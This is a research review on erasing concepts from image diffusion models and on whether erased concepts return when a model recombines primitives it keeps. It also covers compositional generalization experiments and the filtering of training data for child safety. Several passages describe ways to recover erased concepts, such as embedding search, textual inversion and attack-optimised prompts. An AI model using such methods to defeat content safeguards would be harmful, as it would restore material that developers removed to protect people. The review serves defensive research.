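# Whether erased image concepts can be recomposed from what a diffusion model retains

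## How concepts are erased, and what recomposing one would mean

Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen target concept, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character or a kind of object, while keeping its other abilities intact. Developers train image generators on billions of pictures from the web, including copyrighted artworks, private photographs and explicit material that they may later have to remove. Retraining a large model from scratch for every removal costs too much, so since 2023 researchers have developed ways to edit a trained model instead.

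Such an edit usually starts from a name, such as "zebra", and changes the model so that the word no longer produces a zebra. But a zebra looks a lot like a horse with black and white stripes, and the model can still draw horses and stripes. Whether it can combine them into a zebra again depends on what the edit changed, and therefore on how the model turns a prompt into a picture.

### From prompt to picture

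Most erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights are public. It is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, steered by a text prompt. During training, the developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network predict that noise from three things: the noisy picture x, the caption c and a time step t, which marks how noisy the picture is. The training loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. Generation runs the other way. The network takes pure noise, predicts which part to remove, removes a little, and repeats this for perhaps 50 steps until a picture is left. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation, and a decoder expands the result at the end.)

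A text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network then connect the embeddings to places in the picture. For each place in the half-finished picture, a layer computes a query vector q. From each token embedding c, it computes a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c, where W_k and W_v are learned weight matrices. It compares each query with every key, turns the matches into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. If the prompt contains "zebra", the match with that token should be strong where the animal is taking shape, so the token's value influences what the network predicts there.

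The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the words around a concept's name also carry traces of the concept. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and Stable Diffusion still generated a puppy. Some of what the model has learned about an object is also stored in layers that don't take the prompt as input. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) examined the network as it generated two similar cars from different prompts. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other, contributed to the car whether or not the prompt contained the word "car".

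One more ingredient makes the prompt count. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. The technique is called classifier-free guidance:

ε̃(x,c,t) = ε(x,t) + α[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

Here ε(x,c,t) is the predicted noise with the prompt, ε(x,t) is the predicted noise without it, and α is a number above 1. The difference in square brackets is the guidance, the part of the prediction that comes from the prompt and pushes the picture towards it. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it as an image, they could see the concept's styles and patterns. Researchers can also add and subtract the guidance of several prompts, as one experiment described later does with an erased zebra.

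### Editing a finished model

The same 2023 paper introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which later work routinely uses as a baseline. The idea is to make an image less probable the better it fits the target concept c. In symbols, the edited model should follow P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c|x)^η, where the star marks the original model and η sets the strength of the edit. Bayes' rule turns P\*(c|x) into a comparison between the model with the prompt and the model without it, and a standard identity turns gradients of log probability into noise predictions. What comes out is a new training target for the prompt c:

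ε(x,c,t) ← ε\*(x,t) − η[ε\*(x,c,t) − ε\*(x,t)]

The bracketed term is the guidance from the previous formula with its sign reversed. Given the prompt "golf ball", the edited network should predict what the original would predict with no prompt, shifted away from golf balls by an amount that η controls.

ESD needs no training pictures because the model generates its own. One copy of the model stays frozen while another changes. At each of 1,000 updates, the changing copy partly generates an image from the concept's name, the frozen copy predicts the noise with and without the name, and the update moves the changing copy's prediction towards the target above. The effect depends on which weights change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so it acts mainly when the name appears in the prompt, which suits artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other weights, weakens the concept more globally,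 and was used for objects.

The results for objects were good but uneven. The share of golf ball images that a classifier recognised fell from 97.4% to 5.8%. For churches it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. The edits also affected classes they were meant to preserve, lowering average accuracy on them from 78.2% to 63.2%. The objective covers only the model's response to the concept's name, not to a description such as "a small white ball with dimples".

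ESD also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) choose a replacement. Their method, concept ablation, overwrites the target with a broader or similar anchor concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" (a famous internet cat) produces an ordinary cat. They generate 1,000 images from prompts that contain the anchor, put the target's name into those prompts, and train the network until its prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "a cute little cat". This takes about five minutes per concept. When they changed only the text embeddings, a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought Grumpy Cat back. Changing the cross-attention weights was more robust.

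Both methods need a training loop. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, does without one. It looks for new cross-attention matrices W that minimise

Σ‖W c_i − W_old c_i\*‖² + Σ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase and is smallest when each embedding c_i produces the keys and values that its replacement c_i\* produced before the edit. The second covers the concepts to preserve and is smallest when their outputs stay the same. Because W acts linearly, a single matrix formula gives the best solution (hence "closed-form" editing), and the whole edit takes less than a minute. UCE could erase 100 artists' styles at once before image quality suffered. It changes only the matrices through which the prompt influences the image, though, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

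A year later, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, brought an erased concept back by feeding a UCE-edited model a vector c′ that minimises Σ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖². In the edited model, c′ produces nearly the same keys and values as the erased word c produced in the original. This minimisation also has a closed-form solution. Their method, RECE, therefore erases c′ with the UCE formula, solves for the next such vector, and repeats this for a few rounds. A penalty keeps c′ small, because without it, erasing c′ spoiled unrelated images. The process takes about three seconds.

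RECE is a fast version of adversarial training, a more general strategy that searches for an input that defeats the erasure and then erases that input too. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which alternates between two steps. The first alters the prompt slightly until the edited model's predictions resemble the original model's predictions for the target concept. The second applies the ESD objective to the altered prompt. On its own, this procedure badly damaged ordinary images, so the team added a loss term that keeps the model's predictions for a set of unrelated prompts close to the original model's. They also found that editing the text encoder worked better than editing the denoising network, and that other diffusion models could use the edited encoder as a drop-in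 replacement.

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) separates the search for embeddings that recover a concept from the final erasure. The first stage alternates between erasing the concept and recovering it by textual inversion, which fits a new word embedding to a set of example pictures. This stage records every embedding that brings the concept back. By the end, the model resists attack but draws everything else poorly, so the method discards it. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from the recorded embeddings and towards anchor concepts that protect the model's ability to draw everything else.

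All of these methods start from a model that has already learned the target. Data filtering instead removes pictures of the target before training, so in principle the model never learns it, but this takes a lot of compute. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered for explicit images took about 150,000 GPU-hours, and the filter still let some explicit content through. The section on models trained without other concepts discusses how well filtering works for them.

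### Which methods work on newer models

Newer generators such as FLUX, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, and Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer in place of the U-Net, the denoising network in the models above. The transformer predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move from noise towards a picture, instead of predicting noise. Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *MOSAIC* that most erasure methods target the older design and do not carry over directly to the newer one.

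The simpler methods also work on flow-matching models, with some adaptation. ESD's objective keeps its form when velocities replace noise predictions. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared ESD, UCE and concept ablation with its own new method on FLUX. ESD and UCE each cut the number of recognisable images of the cartoon character Stitch from 100 in 100 to zero. UCE was much weaker on broad visual concepts, and *GEM* left it out of the Stable Diffusion 3 test because it does not adapt easily to that model. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) similarly reports that UCE on FLUX suppressed most objects but left traces of churches and gas pumps. It also calls ESD incompatible with flow-matching models because ESD works on predicted noise. That can only be true of the unadapted version, since *GEM* and *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) both test ESD on FLUX.

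The adversarial methods have transferred less well to models of this type. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* found no direct support for them there, and Grebe and colleagues, who did not test their own method against deliberate circumvention, describe the transfer as non-trivial. *TEA* (2026) avoids the problem by fine-tuning only the text encoder, until prompts for the target become indistinguishable from prompts for an anchor. Because it leaves the image network unchanged, it is easy to adapt to recent architectures. Evidence about the most thorough erasures still comes mainly from older versions of Stable Diffusion.

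### What a returning zebra would prove

Suppose someone erases "zebra" from a model, and the prompt "zebra" now produces an empty field. The model keeps "horse" and "black and white stripes", which are primitives, or simpler concepts that survive the edit. Someone then combines the two, and a zebra appears. This has at least three possible explanations, with quite different consequences for anyone who relies on the erasure.

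One possibility is recomposition, in which the model no longer stores any knowledge of zebras but assembles one from parts such as horses and stripes, much as it might draw a horse with green spots. In that case the erasure succeeded, and erasing zebras more aggressively would achieve nothing. Preventing the model from generating zebras would require restricting horses, stripes or the combination of the two.

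Another possibility is residual knowledge, meaning that the model still retains what it learned about zebras. The edit would have cut only the connection from the word "zebra", and "horse" plus "stripes" would reach that knowledge by another route. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish steering a model away from a concept from destroying what it has learned about the concept. They note that an edited model's picture of an empty field is weak evidence of destruction, because a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture from a string of random letters. The vector that Gong and colleagues computed is evidence of residual knowledge, at least for UCE. If this explanation is right, a more thorough erasure should help.

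The third possibility is a scope gap, in which the target returns because the erasure covered only some of its names or subtypes. An edit might cover "zebra" but miss "Grévy's zebra", or miss a misspelling, as with Grumpy Cat. For this reason, the MACE paper by Lu and colleagues lists "generality" among its requirements, meaning that an erasure should also block synonyms of the target phrase. A longer list of names may be enough to close the gap.

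It will rarely be clear from the picture alone whether the model composed a zebra from the two primitives or drew on what it had retained about zebras. "A horse with black and white stripes" describes a zebra, so a model that trained on many zebra photographs may respond by using what it learned from them. Small details can help distinguish the two cases. A zebra built only from the primitives ought to look like a painted horse, with a horse's long mane and tail. A short upright mane and a tufted tail, if the prompt didn't mention them, suggest that the model still retains information about zebras.

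A much better test uses a second model that never saw a zebra in training. If the same combination of primitives produces a zebra there, recomposition is possible and residual knowledge isn't needed to explain the result. If the combination works only in the edited model, residual knowledge is the likely explanation. But this comparison requires training a model from scratch, with a filter that catches every zebra, including those in the background of pictures with captions about something else.

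Easier tests use the edited model itself, but their results need more careful interpretation. A researcher can test for zebras with inputs that contain neither horses nor stripes, for example by having the edited model complete a half-finished zebra from the original model. Success suggests that the edited model retains some knowledge of zebras, but does not show that this knowledge produced the zebra in the striped-horse experiment. A researcher can also erase "stripes" as well as "zebra" and repeat the original prompt. If a zebra still appears, the model cannot have built it from the concept of stripes, assuming the second erasure worked. If no zebra appears, the result is ambiguous, since "stripes" may have been either an ingredient or a cue for stored zebras.

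Scope gaps are the easiest explanation to check, by erasing the missing names too and repeating the test. Srivatsan and colleagues did roughly this with churches. Erasing the synonyms along with the word stopped ordinary prompts from producing churches, but textual inversion still brought them back, so a scope gap could not fully explain that model's behavior. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a model that retains only some features of zebras might well fill in the rest from horses.

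### How researchers measure an erasure

All of these tests require deciding whether a picture contains a zebra. Researchers generate too many pictures to look at each one, so most papers use one or both of two automatic measures.

Classifier accuracy is the share of generated images that a separate image-recognition network assigns to the target class. For objects, this network is often ResNet-50, which sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. In the ESD tests, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class and counted how often the classifier's top prediction was the target class. The measure depends on how well the classifier recognises what the generator draws. Before editing, the classifier recognised 15.6% of Stable Diffusion's cassette players. Either the generator drew them badly or the classifier failed to recognise them, and in both cases the fall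 to 0.6% after erasure is much weaker evidence of erasure than the same final figure would be for golf balls.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a piece of text, here the name of the target. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and texts in a common space, where matching ones lie close together, and the score is their similarity in that space. It needs no fixed list of categories, so it also works for styles and unusual objects. However, it measures only the degree of resemblance, with no clear line between present and absent. In the 2025 tests by Lu and colleagues, images from the unedited model scored about 30 for the target, and images from the edited models scored between roughly 20 and 24 on ordinary prompts. In that narrow range, the score can contradict the classifier. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the target, scored 24.3 against 22.4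 for UCE, so UCE looked more thorough. But gradient ascent looked more thorough by classifier accuracy, which was 0.6% for gradient ascent and 4.4% for UCE. A striped horse is hard to score this way because it resembles a zebra to some degree, whatever the model has retained.

Some recent work uses a general-purpose AI model to judge the images instead. Grebe and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for celebrities and cartoon characters, after checking that it recognised the target in over 99% of images from the unedited model. That check shows that Gemini can recognise a normal image of a character such as Stitch, but not how it judges a version that is partly erased or that a model has put together from parts.

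## Whether diffusion models can combine attributes they have only seen apart

A model with no stored knowledge of zebras can only draw one by combining a horse and stripes in a way it has never seen. The ability to make such new combinations is called compositional generalization. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) formally defines the standard case, in which the training data contain every individual value, such as every colour and every shape, but only some of the pairings, and the model can still produce the rest.

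Outsiders seldom know what large commercial models were trained on, so it is hard to test whether these models can combine attributes they have only seen apart. If such a model draws a cat eating sushi with chopsticks, it may have composed the scene itself or seen a similar one in training. The clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers train from scratch on simple shapes, choosing which combinations to leave out of the training data.

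### Experiments with circles and triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used objects that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training images showed only four of the eight possible combinations: large red circles and the three that differ from them in one attribute (large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles). The model received three binary digits instead of a text prompt, so a misreading of language could not cause a failure.

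The model learned to draw all four missing kinds. By the 4th epoch (pass through the training data), it had shapes and sizes roughly right, but its objects were still mostly red at the 10th. Around the 20th epoch, it learned to use blue in kinds that combine blue with one other change, such as large blue triangles. The small blue triangle, which combines all three changes, didn't come out blue until around the 40th.

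Simple arithmetic explains part of the delay. A picture shows a small blue triangle only if all three attributes are right, so Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers, one per attribute, gave to the correct answers. If each attribute is right half the time, as with guessing, all three are right in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of pictures. At 95% each, the figure is 86%. Most of the gain comes late: raising each attribute from 50% to 65% adds 15 percentage points to the joint score, while raising each from 80% to 95% adds about 35. (This assumes that errors in different attributes are independent.)

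The same reasoning applies to learning over time. Suppose a model needs n separate abilities and has a probability p of acquiring each one at any training step. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1 and three abilities, the model has a 65% chance of having any given ability after 10 steps, but only a 28% chance of having all three. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 88%. Under this formula, complicated combinations take longer to acquire than simple ones, but the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities, n.

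Multiplication explains only part of the suddenness. An additive score rises smoothly over the same period, so some of the suddenness comes from the choice of measure. For an erased concept, the joint score is the relevant one, since a horse without stripes is not a zebra. The rest of the suddenness comes from colour, which the model learned to control much later than shape or size. A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), found that a model learns an attribute faster when changing it alters the picture more. For example, increasing the contrast between the red and blue used in the experiment made the model learn colour sooner.

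The choice of training examples matters too. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues arranged the data so that the only small objects were blue triangles. When they requested small circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in its data separated "small" from "triangle". Further training with large blue triangles left the error in place, and adding small circles made the model forget some of what it had learned before.

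Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much variety a model needs. They trained models on four or eight shapes in eight or sixteen colours, always with about 15,000 images, and varied how many colours each shape came in. Accuracy on pairings missing from training was near 40% with two colours per shape on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Training on more images of the same pairings did not consistently improve accuracy. Okawa's model succeeded even though its training triangles came in just one colour and one size, probably because there is much less to learn with two values per attribute.

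Most other pairs of attributes followed the same pattern. For colour and number of objects, accuracy on the count rose from 38% to 97% when the training data included 75% of the combinations instead of 25%. Shape and number were an exception. Even at 75%, the shape was right in only 10% of cases, and in most pictures the objects touched and merged into one.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

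A model may be able to make a combination before a prompt can produce it. Park and colleagues trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue ones. With ordinary inputs, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. But from about 6,000 steps, every run could produce small blue circles when the team either added the component that represents "blue" to the model's internal activations or used an input that specified a stronger blue than the training data contained.

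Before that point nothing worked, including classifier-free guidance. The model drew whichever familiar circle was closest, such as a small red one. It therefore seems to first learn to vary colour and size separately, and later (or never) learn to connect the input to that ability. In support of this, the team moved the component that processes the input from a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. Those versions could then draw small blue circles from about the point when the other two methods began to work.

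A test with photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The training data contained no women with hats, and prompting for them still failed after two million training steps, but changing the model's internal activations produced them. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) also reports evidence that pretrained diffusion models encode combinations absent from their training data, and uses simpler patterns recovered from the model to guide it towards those combinations.

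A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't make something. If an edited model draws a plain horse in response to "a horse with black and white stripes", it may be unable to combine horses with stripes, or the prompt may fail to trigger an ability it has. Success by unusual means is also ambiguous. Park's models had never seen a small blue circle, so when a change to their activations produced one, it could not have come from stored examples. Likewise, bringing back a zebra by manipulating a model's internals doesn't by itself show that the model retained the concept of a zebra, at least if the manipulation supplies the stripes.

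Incomplete captions are one reason prompts fail. When Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in some captions for red triangles, the models learned to treat redness as part of being a triangle. As they hid the word more often, prompts for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and finally red ones. They compare this to an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing each attribute from the training labels only 10% of the time made several unseen combinations fail, even though the test inputs were complete. Captions on the web leave out far more than that. Someone who captions a photograph of a zebra has little reason to mention stripes, so a model has to learn what "striped" means mostly from other things, such as shirts and awnings.

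Farid and colleagues also found that the type of generator matters. They compared a diffusion model with MaskGIT, which builds pictures from a fixed set of discrete tokens. The diffusion model could draw a blond man who wasn't smiling after training only on other combinations, while MaskGIT produced a badly distorted face. Intermediate designs showed that the advantage came from predicting continuous values rather than from removing noise itself. Recomposition is therefore more plausible for the diffusion models that most erasure methods target than for generators like MaskGIT.

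### Why some combinations work: locality

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) presents a theory of when composition succeeds. The theory concerns the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. The score is equivalent to the noise prediction apart from sign and scale. It is local if the change at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and only one or a few parts of the prompt. For example, in a picture with a dog on the left and a cat on the right, the word "cat" should not affect the dog's pixels.

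The mathematics builds on an earlier paper that Bradley co-wrote, *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025). Suppose each condition c_j controls its own region M_j of the picture, and the regions don't overlap. The probability of the whole picture x is then a product:

p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(x_rest | no condition) × p(x_M₁ | c₁) × … × p(x_M_k | c_k)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a pixel in region M₁ appears in only one term of that sum. Its score therefore depends only on c₁ and the other pixels in M₁. Bradley also proves the converse, so a picture distribution has this structure exactly when its score is local in this way. A model with such a score can handle a new combination easily, because within each region it only has to do what it did in training.

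To test this, Bradley trained models on scenes of one to three simple objects, with their locations given, and then requested more objects. The models had the same training images and differed mainly in how they received the locations. One received a grid marking every object and could place up to seven. Another received the same locations as a list and could place only three. A third, whose grid marked only one object per training image, could place only two. Only the first model had a local score. In the other two, the predictions near a requested location were unaffected by that request or were affected by distant ones. Bradley then rebuilt the two failing models so that their scores had to be local, and with the same training data both could place nine objects. This is good evidence that locality causes the success, at least for separate objects in a simple scene.

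A zebra is a different case, because the stripes and the horse occupy the same pixels. The theory can cover this case if the model represents the two separately, with one group of features responding to "striped" and another to "horse". *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) takes the related view that diffusion models build images from features at several levels and can reuse one image's low-level features in a new one. Overlapping parts also cause difficulty when researchers add a model's predictions for separate prompts, a technique covered in a later section. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) combined a couch with a wall painting much more successfully than with a coffee table, which needs some of the same floor space.

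There is some evidence that large models keep overlapping concepts apart, but it is limited. Bradley examined SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with a prompt that assigned a horse, a dog and a cat to different parts of the picture. Each word had nearly the same influence everywhere in the picture, and SDXL rarely placed all three animals correctly. Inside the network, concepts of different types, such as an animal and an art style, had a similarity of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts of the same type. In the ideal case, the theory predicts a similarity of zero between concepts that compose. The test didn't include textures, so it doesn't show whether "striped" and "horse" are separate. However, a model trained on a known set of photographs could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that its training data didn't contain.

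### What large models still get wrong

Benchmarks for large models test several kinds of combination: counts, spatial relations, actions such as holding or wearing, and attribute binding, which means giving each attribute to the right object. Given a prompt for a black kite and a green bear, a model that fails at binding might draw a black bear. On GenEval, a widely used set of 553 prompts from 2023, the best model at the time scored 0.61 out of 1, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). *EPIC* (2026), a method that uses a multimodal language model during generation, reaches 0.90.

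These scores are imprecise. *EPIC* checked the 41 images that GenEval's automatic evaluator had marked as counting failures and judged 35 of those images to be correct. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen et al., 2026) found practically no correlation between GenEval's scores and reference ratings of the same images, and only a weak correlation (0.22) for its own replacement. The tests are also fairly easy, since most prompts in existing benchmarks contain only two main objects (*CoBind*, 2026).

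According to the same survey, models are still weakest at counting and exact positioning. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, tested four commercial systems on 48 difficult prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while the other two scored around 65. The top two lost points mainly for wrong counts and malformed objects. The test is small and another Gemini model did the scoring, so Gemini's 2.5-point lead over FLUX.2 doesn't mean much.

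When a model fails to draw a rare combination, it typically draws the object as it usually looks. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a model that can draw both dolphins and thorns but tends to leave out the thorns when asked for a dolphin with thorns. In the experiments by Okawa and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a coloured panda it changed the background or the lighting instead. When Abdoli asked four systems for a mailbox in the shape of a car, two drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels. Models can succeed on rare combinations, however. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) compared a model's results with its training data and found that the model succeeded on some relations that appeared there ten times or fewer and failed on some common ones.

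Scale helps less than these rising scores might suggest. Newer models are larger, but they also differ in their data, captions and training methods, so we can't tell from the scores which change raised them. When Sethi and colleagues made a model about fourteen times larger in controlled tests, it got better at counts and positions outside its training range, but not at sizes or angles. More data of the same kind doesn't help much either. *VSC* (2025) trained versions of Stable Diffusion on synthetic images designed to teach attribute binding. Results improved steadily up to 30,000 images, but little from there to 90,000. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which studied vision models more generally, found that new concepts and combinations helped while more examples of familiar ones didn't.

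Some models fail to follow a prompt even though they have learned the concepts in it. *DRM* (2026) tuned an image model with a reward based only on human preferences between pictures, and its GenEval scores rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for counting and from 0.52 to 0.70 for attribute binding. Since the reward did not specifically teach counting, the model probably had much of the ability already, as Park's account of hidden capabilities would predict. *FoLA* (2026) reports something similar for BAGEL, an open model that can both interpret and generate images. BAGEL detected the error in 48% of the pictures it was shown in which a version of its own generator had failed to follow the prompt.

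### When to expect an unseen combination to work

The most important condition is that the training data shows each part in several different settings, with captions that name it. Horses easily meet this condition, and so do stripes, which appear on clothes, flags and furniture. Golf balls are a harder case because the training data includes plenty of small white balls, but probably few dimpled balls that aren't golf balls. If so, "dimpled" may be as closely tied to golf balls as "small" was to triangles in Okawa's experiment, and the model might have no separate concept of dimples after a thorough erasure.

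Each attribute also has to lie within the range the model has seen. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels. The models could reliably draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels, but failed at 27. A request outside the range can spoil other attributes too. When the team asked a model for an object in a position outside its training range, the object also had the wrong shape in 68% of cases, although its colour was always right. Recomposition can therefore recombine familiar features, but it can't be expected to supply a feature that only the erased concept had.

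The number of requirements also matters. If a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will satisfy two of them in 90% of pictures, five in 77% and ten in 60%. A horse with stripes involves only two, though the model has to override its tendency to give horses plain coats. A zebra with the right mane, tail, ears and pattern of stripes involves many more. So a model that builds zebras from parts should produce rough ones often and accurate ones much less often, provided that the erasure hasn't damaged its ability to combine things.

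## Models trained without the concept

The cleanest tests of recomposition use models trained without any pictures of the target. Few such tests exist, because a researcher has to either train an image generator from scratch or find a concept that appeared only after an existing generator's training ended.

### A character newer than the model

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a stand-in for a perfectly filtered model. Their target concept was Sprigatito, a green, cat-like Pokémon that came out in November 2022, after the model was trained. The training data did include plenty of cats, leaves and older Pokémon.

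The team asked the model for Sprigatito by name and through 20 descriptions from ChatGPT, generating five images for each. None showed the character. After the team trained the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images.

The failure is some evidence that a model can't easily build a specific character from its parts, but the test is very small. It used twenty descriptions with five images each, and no successes in 100 images is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. All the descriptions were also of one character, Sprigatito, which is hard to reproduce. "A small green cat" fits many creatures, but a picture of Sprigatito has to match a particular design in its ears, markings, colours and proportions, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 isn't good at meeting that many requirements at once. A zebra is much easier to describe, and a picture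 of any zebra would count as a success.

The 200 pictures supplied the character from outside, so the success after training isn't recomposition. Assuming that few of those pictures showed glasses, the model did combine the character with glasses, which it had already learned. The result also shows that a model can learn a new concept from a couple of hundred pictures. So if an edited model draws zebras again after training on 200 zebra photographs, that alone is no evidence that it had retained anything about zebras. A researcher would have to show that it relearns them faster than a model that had never learned them.

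The name made a difference too. "Sprigatito" contains *gatito*, Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so the team repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled into "Gtriiaostp". The model learned to draw the character under this name and could put it in a forest, but it didn't reliably add glasses until the team trained the text encoder as well as the image network. It then succeeded in 85 of 100 images. The figure of 87 also comes from training both parts, and one of the authors judged the images. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that a model may be able to make a combination before a prompt can produce it.

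### Leaving out 869 kinds of object

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They kept 131 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all dogs and their relatives, and left out the other 869, such as garbage trucks. They trained a U-Net like Stable Diffusion's and a transformer on this reduced set, and separate copies of each on all of ImageNet. When prompted with the name of one of the 869 classes, the models trained on all of ImageNet drew it recognisably in 67% (U-Net) and 56% (transformer) of images, compared with 2% and 0% for the models trained on the reduced set.

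The team also described objects without naming them, for example "a small red beetle with black spots" for a ladybird. The U-Net trained on everything drew the right object in 32% of these images, and the one trained on dogs did so in 3%. This suggests that when an ordinary model draws a ladybird from a description, it relies mostly on having seen ladybirds.

In a further version, the team trained the transformer on all the images but removed the identity of the 869 classes from the captions, so that an assault rifle on sand became a dark object on sand. The model drew the right class in only 3% of images when they asked for it by name, but in 30% when they described it, compared with 40% for the transformer trained on full captions. An erasure that removes only the link between a name and its images should behave similarly. It would look almost perfect in a test that uses the name, but the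 model would keep about three quarters of its ability to draw the object from a description.

Besides the 869 classes, the dog-only models also lack many of the parts, because they have hardly seen wheels, wings or polished metal. The team's own design, which gives the paper its title, helps to check how much those missing parts matter. A Pristine model trains on all the pictures, but a separate branch of the network handles the identity of the target classes, while a shared branch learns colours, materials, poses and backgrounds. The developer then detaches the targets' branch so that the model should no longer be able to draw Batman, for example, but should still be able to draw masks, capes and suits.

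Some of the parts carried over. The Pristine model was better than the dog-only model at drawing dogs in materials that are rare in dog photographs, such as bronze. But its success rate with described objects was still only 3% on the U-Net. Its wider range of colours and materials didn't help it draw the missing objects, probably because most of those objects also have shapes that aren't found in dogs or backgrounds.

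In a second experiment, the filtered data kept many more shapes that the model could combine. The team removed 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and several harmless things, from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. This removed about 38% of the data. The filtered model drew the requested category in 0.11% of cases, compared with 29% for the unfiltered one. These prompts asked for the category explicitly, so they don't test whether a description could produce it. On a separate benchmark of ten copyrighted characters, the filtered model's rate was 1.2% with all prompts and 1.1% with prompts optimised by an attack algorithm, so the failure with Sprigatito probably wasn't due to chance. The filtered model was also somewhat worse at following harmless prompts, scoring 79.3 on a standard test, compared with 84.2 for the unfiltered model.

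### The child-safety case for separating training data

Composition matters a great deal in child protection, the main subject of the paper by Creţu and colleagues. Developers can remove known abuse images from training data, but a model that learned about children from ordinary photographs and about sexual content from images of adults might combine the two.

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) therefore recommends that developers of open-source models keep images of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, wrote the guidance with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. The guidance cites the experiments with circles and triangles by Okawa and colleagues as background. It acknowledges that when and how models can combine separately learned attributes is an open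 question, and says only that separating the data makes misuse more difficult.

When Thorn (2024) announced the principles behind the guidance that April, nine companies had committed to them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists data separation among the company's commitments. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still described composition as a real risk and called on more companies to address it.

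Stability AI faced this choice before the guidance existed, when it released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model can't contain both children and adult content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. The company removed the adult content, though its filter missed some.

Users also noticed that the new model no longer imitated artists such as Greg Rutkowski when a prompt named them. Mostaque said this came from a change in how the model encodes text, and that the company had not filtered out the artists (Fortune, 2022). A missing ability therefore doesn't show that the training data lacked the concept, unless the rest of the model stayed the same.

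### How much protection a filter gives

Creţu and colleagues wanted to find out whether filtering out children would work. They could not legally or ethically test this on abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. "Child" was the concept to filter, and glasses stood in for the abusive content.

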